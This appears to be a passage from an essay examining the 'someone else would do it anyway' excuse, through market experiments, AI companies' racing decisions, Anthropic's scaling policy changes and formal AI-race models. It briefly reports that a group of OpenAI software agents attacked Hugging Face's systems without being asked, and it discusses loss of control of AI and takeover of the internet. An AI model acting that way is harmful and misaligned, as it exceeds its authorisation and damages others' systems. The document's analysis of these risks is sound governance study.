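Each experimental market had five buyers and five sellers, and every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trades earned a buyer and seller up to €3.80 between them, but the last earned only €0.20. Everybody had the same costs at each stage, so traders who had held back gained no advantage later. The markets differed in how much one person could trade.

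| Limit on each trader | Share of possible trades made | Traders who tried to make the 20-cent trades |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three units, in a market three times as large | 78.3% | 32% |
| None | 99.0% | 83% |

Trading more units made little difference to the total when nobody could take over another person's share. Without a limit, people traded almost everything, although only 9 per cent of the same participants had been willing to cancel a donation for 20 cents when deciding alone.

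The behaviour of the more scrupulous participants favours the replacement logic over selection. Ziegler and colleagues had measured everyone's scruples beforehand by asking how much money they would need to cancel a donation. If selection were responsible, the more scrupulous half should have stayed out of the last trades in the unlimited market, but 72 per cent of them tried to make those trades, compared with 94 per cent of the less scrupulous half.

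The researchers then formed groups of people with roughly average scruples and told the members that this was how they had been grouped. These groups made 99.8 per cent of possible trades, while groups that mixed the most and least scrupulous people made 100 per cent. The result for the average groups is the strongest evidence of the three, because it shows that nearly all possible trades can happen in a market without any unscrupulous members.

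Finally, the researchers changed how much trading participants expected from others. Some traders saw figures from an earlier session in which 8.5 traders on average had tried to make the thirteenth trade, and others saw figures from a session in which nobody had. Among those who moved first at that point, 70 per cent tried to trade if they had seen the higher figure, compared with 44 per cent if they had seen that nobody tried. This fits the replacement logic, but seeing that others trade may also make trading seem normal. When the researchers asked participants how likely it was that a trade depended on them, the answers were unrelated to their estimates of how many others would trade. Participants may therefore have been copying others as much as reasoning about their own influence.

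Each trader in the unlimited market could truthfully say that the trades would happen anyway, but mainly because the others were acting on the same thought. Taking part also led traders to underestimate how much the other participants cared about the donations, which would make the excuse more convincing the next time.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest limiting how much each firm may sell, so that one firm's refusal to sell would again reduce total sales. A tradable industry-wide quota could have the opposite effect, because another firm can use any permit that a scrupulous one gives up. They also doubt that removing one bad company, such as the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, helps much if others can take over its sales.

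### Flights, shirts and apples

In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tested the excuse on 2,369 adults in Germany. Each chose between a cheap flight and a more expensive train from Munich to Paris, between ordinary and organic cotton shirts, and between apples from New Zealand and Germany. For a fifth of participants, the researchers carried out one choice, either paying out the price difference or funding an equivalent cut in emissions.

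A control group saw only the prices and emissions. A second group also read neutral facts, for example that both kinds of ticket were still available and other people faced the same decision. A third read those facts and a replacement excuse, for example that the plane would fly anyway and someone else might take the seat. A fourth read the facts and a "waste excuse", that the seat might stay empty. The table shows how much larger the share of people choosing the higher-emission option was in each group than in the control group, in percentage points.

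| Higher-emission choice | Facts only | Replacement excuse | Waste excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | +3.4 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Ordinary shirt | +3.8 | +5.4 | +11.5 |
| New Zealand apples | −0.9 | +0.9 | +7.9 |

These preliminary results are weak evidence that the replacement excuse has an effect. The effect was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only for the flight. The fair comparison is with people who read the same facts without the excuse, and that gap was about two points for each product, which chance could easily produce.

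The waste excuse worked much better, though it depends on the opposite prediction, that nobody else will take the consumer's place. Both excuses imply that the harm is already done, and that may matter more to consumers than what other people would do. Both also leave out the possibility that airlines will schedule fewer flights if enough seats stay empty.

### Whether a clear norm blocks the excuse

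Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments on whether people use the replacement excuse to justify selfish acts. They concluded that their data were consistent with a clear social norm limiting the excuse's effect. Their 2017 working paper of the same title was more definite, reporting that people did not use the excuse when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral, but were more inclined to act selfishly when no norm existed and someone else could take their place.

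Ziegler and colleagues seem to contradict this. They paid participants to guess how most others in their session would rate a trade that cancelled a donation. The average guess was about "somewhat socially inappropriate" in all three markets, so participants broke a norm even in the market where they traded almost everything.

The strength of the norm may explain part of the difference. "Somewhat inappropriate" is a mild judgment of taking a euro from a vaccine fund. When Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir asked a similar question about the leprosy surgery, 61 of 62 people expected disapproval, and the most common answer was "very inappropriate". Norms may also weaken when people watch others break them, and traders in the unlimited market saw one trade after another. Nobody has yet varied both the strength of the norm and the visibility of others' conduct within the same unlimited market, so both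 explanations are guesses.

Differences in the size of the effect are easier to explain. The effect was largest when replacement was close to certain, as in the unlimited market or after someone had destroyed the donation. It was smaller when people overestimated their influence, as in the mouse groups, and smallest in Germany, where participants read only that someone else might take the seat.

### From students to firms

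The traders in these experiments could only trade or abstain, but a firm also decides how carefully to make its product. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole consider such decisions in *The Morality of Markets* (2024). They show that competition need not make suppliers who care about consequences abandon their ethics, though it may lower the standards of the most ethical suppliers.

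In an invented example, leaving out a safety feature would save a firm £1 per item, but its owner would give up £2 per item to keep it. If competition cuts the profit on each item from £5 to £3, the owner still prefers to keep the feature, because it still costs £1 and is still worth £2 to him. Competition changes the decision only when the firm can no longer cover its costs with the feature included. If a profitable firm blames its rivals for its low standards, those standards therefore mostly reflect its own preferences. The fact that someone else would sell the product gives the firm a reason to stay in the market, but it doesn't justify selling the dangerous version.

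Selection may also matter more among firms than it did in the laboratory. Ziegler and colleagues gave everyone the same costs and ran four short rounds, so nobody could go bankrupt or use the profits from cutting corners to expand. The least scrupulous firm in a real industry might buy the others over ten years.

Most participants in the laboratory studies were students deciding anonymously about sums of €20 or less, whereas a company may stand to gain millions. That increases the temptation, but the company may also cause deaths, which should increase its reluctance. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger. Companies also have time to think, as Dow's directors did about napalm, and they face lawsuits and bad publicity. They can lobby for a common rule or make a conditional promise to hold back, but the participants couldn't negotiate any agreement.

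The experimenters also *made* premise 1 true in the unlimited market, by letting anyone take over anyone else's trades at no extra cost. Real rivals often replace only part of what a firm withholds, as with oil. The studies do give a reason to distrust a firm's estimate of how much its rivals would replace, since believing they are replaceable seems to make people more willing to do things they would otherwise refuse.

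These experiments don't show whether the excuse is a good one. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses as its chief financial officer. He said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

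## How AI developers have used the argument

People in the AI industry have pointed to rivals to justify founding companies and to defend what those companies do. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and wrote that if AI was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, which became public through a lawsuit between the two men.

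Altman began with the inevitability argument, then claimed that whoever acted instead would do worse. Musk strongly held this second view. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that he feared its co-founder Demis Hassabis might create a dictatorship based on AI.

Anyone who uses this argument to found a company has to explain why it will be safer than its rival and how its existence will restrain that rival. Altman partly addressed the first question in November 2015, when he proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI later published. But founding OpenAI did not stop Google from developing AI, so the world had two developers instead of one. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk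 founded xAI in 2023. Each new company could cite the existing ones as its reason for entering, and became another rival that the others could cite.

Anthropic's founders planned to influence their rivals rather than displace them. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, calls this a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In a 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic said it was building what it feared partly because some safety research requires access to the most capable models.

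Amodei admits that this strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. There is some evidence of good influence, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first. Nobody has a comparable measure of how much Anthropic has sped up its rivals, so its claim to have reduced the overall risk remains unproven.

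In January 2026 Amodei came close to the plain version of the argument, that whoever took the company's place would do the same. He wrote that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. Mowshowitz read this as a commitment to racing in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By writing "nearly", Amodei conceded that one company's refusal would cause some delay, and by September he was arguing that even a year or two of delay would be very valuable.

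### Anthropic's policy on acting alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company will adopt as its models become more dangerous. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original version of September 2023 committed the company to pause development and deployment, regardless of what other developers did, if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

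Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The company cited a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

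This combines the claim that the replacement would do worse with the claim that refusing would be ruinous. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described "has not yet arisen". Revising a promise openly before it becomes inconvenient is better than breaking it afterwards. But by revising early, Anthropic relied on a prediction about its competitors, and it gave no estimate of how likely they were to go ahead without safeguards or how much worse the result would be.

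Some of Anthropic's reasons had little to do with competitors. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the American government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. It also thought no company could meet some of the higher standards alone, citing a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable states' top-priority operations is "currently not possible". If a safeguard is impossible, however, the old policy would have required a pause, so this explains why the promise might have become hard to keep, but not why keeping it would have been wrong.

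Anthropic still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publish safety goals, whatever its competitors do, though it calls the goals "not hard commitments". It introduced the protections in May 2025 without waiting for anyone else, at what it describes as reasonable cost. Its case against acting alone therefore concerns future safeguards, which it expects to be more expensive.

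An appendix lists two situations in which the company will delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay until it matches their safeguards.

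If a single careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies. The second is conditional, so the least scrupulous rival can defeat it by refusing to cooperate, and it leaves Anthropic to judge the evidence. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, describes the main change as the end of Anthropic's commitment not to release potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". This fairly describes what the company has stopped promising, although it must still explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, retains an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

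### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Defense Department, even though its rivals were plainly willing to replace it. In July 2025 the department had awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. It later demanded the right to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

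On 26 February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic could not in good conscience give way. He argued that current AI was too unreliable to control weapons without human oversight and that mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Neither reason depends on what a competitor would do. He also offered to help the Defense Department move the work to another supplier. The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the measures in court.

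Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. xAI had already agreed to the department's terms for classified work. Premise 1, that another will do the same, was therefore true of Anthropic as a supplier, and it was replaced far faster than Dow was.

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes", but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It would run the models only on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and staff involved. Critics replied that American law already permits much surveillance, such as buying commercial data about people's movements. Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of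 Americans.

Anthropic's refusal made a difference, because it created the public scrutiny under which OpenAI negotiated the added language. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the department's terms, OpenAI might have had less reason to ask for better ones. Replacing Claude also took longer than signing a new contract. It was already running in classified systems, and The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it in strikes on Iran the day after Trump's order.

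But the public cannot see how the department uses any of these models, so it cannot tell whether the refusal prevented any surveillance. The episode is also a narrow test, because Anthropic refused two uses of a model it had already built, and several competitors had similar models ready to sell. It shows how quickly a determined government can find another supplier, but not how quickly rivals would make up for a developer that stopped advancing the technology.

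### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons for having changed his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's software agents had attacked computer systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

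He distinguished pacing from pausing. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would check that they had done so. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

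The plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself to only one of them without waiting for others.

| Step | Who has to act | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like that of employees | Each company | Anthropic has begun, and a White House accord supports outside evaluation |
| Agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | A voluntary accord on controls and audits, while Amodei is still asking for a law on pace |
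| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and its allies, and China | Steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents |

The step Anthropic took alone makes its conduct easier to check but does not require it to slow down. This sacrifice is modest but useful, because conditional commitments to slow down work only if rivals can check on one another. Anthropic also asked governments to require its rivals to take the same step.

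Amodei made slowing down conditional on others doing the same, because a company or country that slowed alone would fall behind. He wrote that a coordinated approach would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He also argued that not building AI would put it in the hands of authoritarian powers, which applies the claim that a competitor would do worse to states instead of companies. Anthropic makes the same case in an analysis of where competition with China might stand in 2028, but adds that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. A larger lead makes an American slowdown less risky, so fear of China is a stronger reason to keep the lead than to develop AI as fast as the lead allows.

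### How rivals and governments responded

Some people at rival companies had reached similar conclusions before the essay appeared. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Pachocki went further than Amodei in one respect, because he hoped companies would slow down before they had agreed on common standards.

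Musk responded to the essay by posting "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI. The previous week, OpenAI had delayed its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed. Within a day, the leaders of four companies that had cited one another for years as reasons to hurry had all endorsed slowing down.

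Their agreement made it harder to claim that restraint was hopeless because no rival would consider it. But a company can endorse a slowdown without giving up much. Martin suggests in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. He also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. Both help explain why the industry's leaders prefer pacing development to pausing it. By mid-November OpenAI had released Astra and an updated version of it, so its delay was short.

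Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". This may have relieved some investor pressure, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

The White House was much less interested in slowing down. In May 2026 Trump had cancelled a signing ceremony for an order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies because he disliked the text. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). Like his defence of arms sales to Saudi Arabia, this argument was about winning rather than harm. He later signed an order without a ceremony.

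On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

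The accord gave the companies a common standard to refer to and mentioned possible future laws. But Basu summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", which is nearly the opposite of a limit on pace. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and treated the matter as largely settled. A company could still cite its rivals as a reason not to slow down, because the accord was voluntary and gave no assurance that they would.

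China was involved in these events through government diplomacy. During a Chinese state visit to the United States in September, the White House took steps to set up the incident hotline, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't require either country to slow down.

### The November sequel

In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI would bring great benefits, and it could be built safely. Only the first reason depends on a rival, so competition can't be his whole explanation for continuing. He would apparently oppose a pause even if every other developer agreed to one.

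He added that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He appears to promise that the company would stop whatever its rivals did, and so to reject the replaceability argument in the most extreme case. This promise is narrower than the one Anthropic dropped in February, which could have required a pause if safeguards for a particular model were not ready in time. The new one applies only if the company concludes that AI cannot be built safely at all.

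The sequel also proposed a law that would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he opposed letting developers use compliance to protect themselves from lawsuits. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. These details count in the company's favour on the test of good faith, because it proposed a rule that would bind itself and asked for little protection in return.

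In January, Amodei presented authoritarian countries as a reason why the democracies could not stop. By November, according to Mowshowitz, he was arguing that China was no reason to refuse to slow down, because America could restrain it in other ways, such as controls on chip exports, and had enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### Critics of the appeal to rivals

Several critics think the companies' appeals to competition mainly help whoever is ahead. Karpf points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) writes that the word "frontier" in this proposal "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". An agreement that slows every company equally keeps the leader ahead, and a leader with a profitable product can afford to wait.

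Hanley and Rao (2026) focus on competition law in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that are allowed to agree to slow their research might also agree to keep prices high or keep newcomers out.

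But a rule that benefits the leading company can still reduce the danger, as the treaty on CFCs did while benefiting DuPont. Musk also endorsed the proposal, although his company was behind, which is some evidence against the idea that slowing down helps only Anthropic. The best answer to Hanley and Rao's worry is for a government to set and enforce the limit, so that the companies don't have to negotiate it among themselves. Amodei's November proposal was a step in that direction.

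Other critics think the leaders are not slowing down at all. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Mok 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). His first post had about 172 million views, and Amodei's essay appeared four days later. The resignation may not have prompted the essay, since Amodei cited other reasons for writing it and may have started before Coxon resigned. Still, Coxon drew far more attention to the danger by leaving publicly than he could have by quietly turning down the job. Anthropic could presumably hire someone else to do his research, but that would not undo this effect.

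## Whether the AI race makes the argument stronger

If one AI developer stopped, several rivals with similar models and plans would remain. That makes the replaceability argument look stronger for AI than it was for most earlier products, but AI also differs from those products in ways that weaken the argument. The table compares frontier AI with three earlier products.

| | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Oil | Napalm | Frontier AI |
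|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | One, working in secret | Many | Several firms able to make it | Several, a few months apart |
| Advantage of being first | Smaller than advocates feared | Little | None | Uncertain |
| Leader's work speeds up followers | Probably | Little | Little | Considerably |
| Hazard strikes the maker too | Only in a war | Yes, slowly | No | Yes, if people lose control of AI |
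| Outsiders can check restraint | Yes, for tests | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Replacement less careful | Advocates feared so | Sometimes dirtier | No sign of it | Uncertain |

The closeness of the rivals helps the argument most. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. AI developers can also try each other's models on the day they come out, whereas the physicists who feared a German bomb had to guess what their rival was doing. If one company declines to build its next model, another will probably have a similar one within a year. Premise 1, that another will do the same, is less certain for models several generations ahead, because money may run short, governments may intervene,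 or an accident may frighten everyone.

People disagree about how much the winner would gain. If the first country to build a superhuman AI could dominate the others permanently, a country that stopped alone might be ruined, and fear of that would be a strong excuse for continuing. According to Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. But the larger prize that strengthens the excuse also makes the race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in AI Races* analyses competitors who trade safety for speed, and concludes that under most assumptions the risk rises, or at least doesn't fall, as small leads become more decisive.

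A leading AI company speeds up its followers far more than Dow or an oil company did. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red", and Google announced its own chatbot about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that models became much better at mathematics and programming if they reasoned at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model four months later. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, a shortcut called distillation. A leader that cites its rivals' progress as proof that stopping would change nothing may have caused some of that progress. A company in fourth place can more plausibly say that it doesn't speed up its rivals.

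A developer that lost control of a superhuman AI would probably suffer with everyone else, whereas napalm never threatened Dow's directors. This gives each rival a selfish reason to stop, which weakens premise 1, but only for rivals who believe in the danger. Winning is also worth less when the danger is shared, because it would hardly matter who had built an AI that nobody could control.

Restraint in AI is harder to check than a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Inspectors can find large data centres, but from the outside a building that trains a new model looks much like one that serves customers. Companies can also make progress with better techniques rather than more chips. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods of checking that one country could use alone and others that need both to cooperate. Until these methods work well, a developer has a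 fair reason to doubt a rival's promise to stop. That doubt is no reason to avoid helping to build them, since helping doesn't require the developer to slow down.

It is hard to judge whether the replacement would be less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first. It cites a 2020 survey of 72 projects in 37 countries that aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match or surpass people across a wide range of mental work. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns, but most were far too small to train a frontier model. If a leading company stopped, its replacement would more likely be another leading company. Some of those companies' founders also entered the field because they thought they would be more careful than their rivals.

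### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe. If it is unsafe, it causes a disaster for everyone.

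A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by d, and the enmity between them is e. The leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e, because if it were any more careful, the other team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level is at most 0.5, so the chance of disaster is at least a half. With an enmity of 0.3, the same lead would allow complete safety.

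Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the gap between the best two tends to shrink. The next table shows this for an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column assumes that the leader is always as careful as it can be without losing the race.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Chance of disaster if every team knows all capabilities |
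|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

Knowing how close rivals are can make an AI race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that cutting a little safety will put it in front. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether cutting corners would gain it anything. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that information can increase or reduce the danger, because rivals may also discover that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile. Proposals to let outsiders inspect AI companies therefore carry a risk. Inspection makes it easier to trust a promise to slow down, but without such a promise, a company may simply learn how close its rival is.

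In this model, if five companies are racing and nobody knows any company's capability, one company leaving lowers the chance of disaster from 80 to 75 per cent. Premise 1 is true, since somebody else will build the AI, but premise 2 is false, since the outcome is better without the fifth company. However, the companies in the model differ only in capability, and all of them would cut corners for the same reward, so the model can't be used to test a company's claim that it is more conscientious than the rivals that would replace it.

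### Models from 2025 and 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

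In the model, each firm can expect to gain from somebody achieving AGI until the number of firms exceeds a critical level. The race then becomes so dangerous that AGI has a negative expected value for the firms, but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms "whether they're in the market or not", so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

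This is almost a pure replaceability argument, and the model shows what is wrong with it. If each extra firm makes the race more dangerous, a firm that stays out makes it somewhat safer. A firm still has a selfish reason to enter, because it could win the whole prize while other people would bear most of the extra danger. But that incentive doesn't show that its entry makes no difference.

The model also suggests that limiting computing power, a popular remedy, could increase the danger in an industry with few firms. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to put into precautions. A firm that can credibly commit to going slowly does better, because its competitors slow down too.

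Companies in a race respond in the opposite way to oil producers, who pump more when one of them holds back. When one company slows down, the others have less to fear from slowing down themselves. If that is right, rivals might make up for less of what a careful AI developer holds back than other oil producers do when one cuts output. But a race for customers also resembles an ordinary market, because a company that stops selling leaves its customers to its rivals, who can spend the extra revenue on development.

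*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that served their joint interests, the period would last 69 months and the risk would fall to about 4 per cent, mainly because safety researchers would have much more time to learn.

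The laboratories race because each wants the prize for being first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan finds that the prize is usually the more important cause. If racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the prize would close over 90 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, even if each laboratory still ignored the danger to the others. The figure falls to 69 per cent if the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent. In both cases, removing the prize would close less of the gap if the other cause were removed first.

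If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. Gan adds that the rivals' response depends on how the prize works and might not help at all. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't slow the race in this model, because it leaves each laboratory free to choose its speed. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, since nobody could get ahead. But real laboratories publish late and keep secrets, and publication would help foreign rivals.

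These numbers illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would go that fast. Gan therefore assumes a race and works out what could be driving it. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent, no strength of contest produces the assumed speed.

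*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on a player's decision to wait or deploy. If a rival will certainly deploy an AI as dangerous as ours, our chance of suffering the disaster is the same whether we deploy or wait. However severe the disaster is, only the prize then counts in the decision.

The disaster cancels out only if premise 1 holds. If waiting made it even slightly less likely that anyone would deploy, a large enough disaster would outweigh any prize. As Gan summarises it, a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh has two firms that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble keeping to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities.

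How careful a replacement would be may depend on whether it still feels behind. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people raced in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind led them to choose the unsafe option. If companies behave similarly, a leader that calls its followers reckless may be partly causing their recklessness. They might be more careful if the leader stopped racing, unless they then felt they were falling behind each other.

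### When staying in the race is safer

Suppose a company thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if it stays in the race, and 25 per cent if it stops but its rivals continue, because they are less careful. If the rivals stop too, the race ends and the risk is zero. Let q be the chance that the rivals continue if the company stops.

If the company stops, the risk is then 25q per cent. Staying is safer only if 25q is more than 20, so q must be above 0.8. This is the earlier formula H − pR, where the company's own harm H is 20, the replacement's harm R is 25 and the chance of replacement p is q.

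A company acting alone has good reason to think that q is above 0.8. If it has five rivals, the race ends only if all five stop. If each has an even chance of stopping and they decide independently, all five will stop one time in 32, so q is about 0.97. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, because the first rival to stop would make it easier for the second to stop, and a new law could stop all of them at once. Even so, anyone who puts q below 0.8 should be able to say what would make the last rival stop.

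The company's estimate of 25 per cent is easier to dispute. The company may have assumed its rivals would keep up their present speed, but they are moving that fast partly because of the company. Without it, they might take longer and learn more about safety along the way. If the extra time lowers the risk from 25 to 22 per cent, staying is safer only if q is above 20/22, or about 0.91. The table gives the threshold for other estimates.

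| Risk if rivals race without the company | Staying is safer only if q is above |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 22% | 0.91 |
| 20% or less | Never safer |

In the last row, stopping is at least as safe as continuing, even if every rival is certain to continue, because the company's extra care prevents no more harm than its extra speed causes. A company that defends itself by saying its rivals are worse therefore has to estimate how much it speeds them up, not just compare its precautions with theirs.

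Assuming that the risk would be nil if the race ended favours stopping too much, because somebody might start the race again later. If that risk were 5 per cent, stopping would carry a risk of 25q + 5(1 − q) per cent, and staying would be safer if q were above 0.75.

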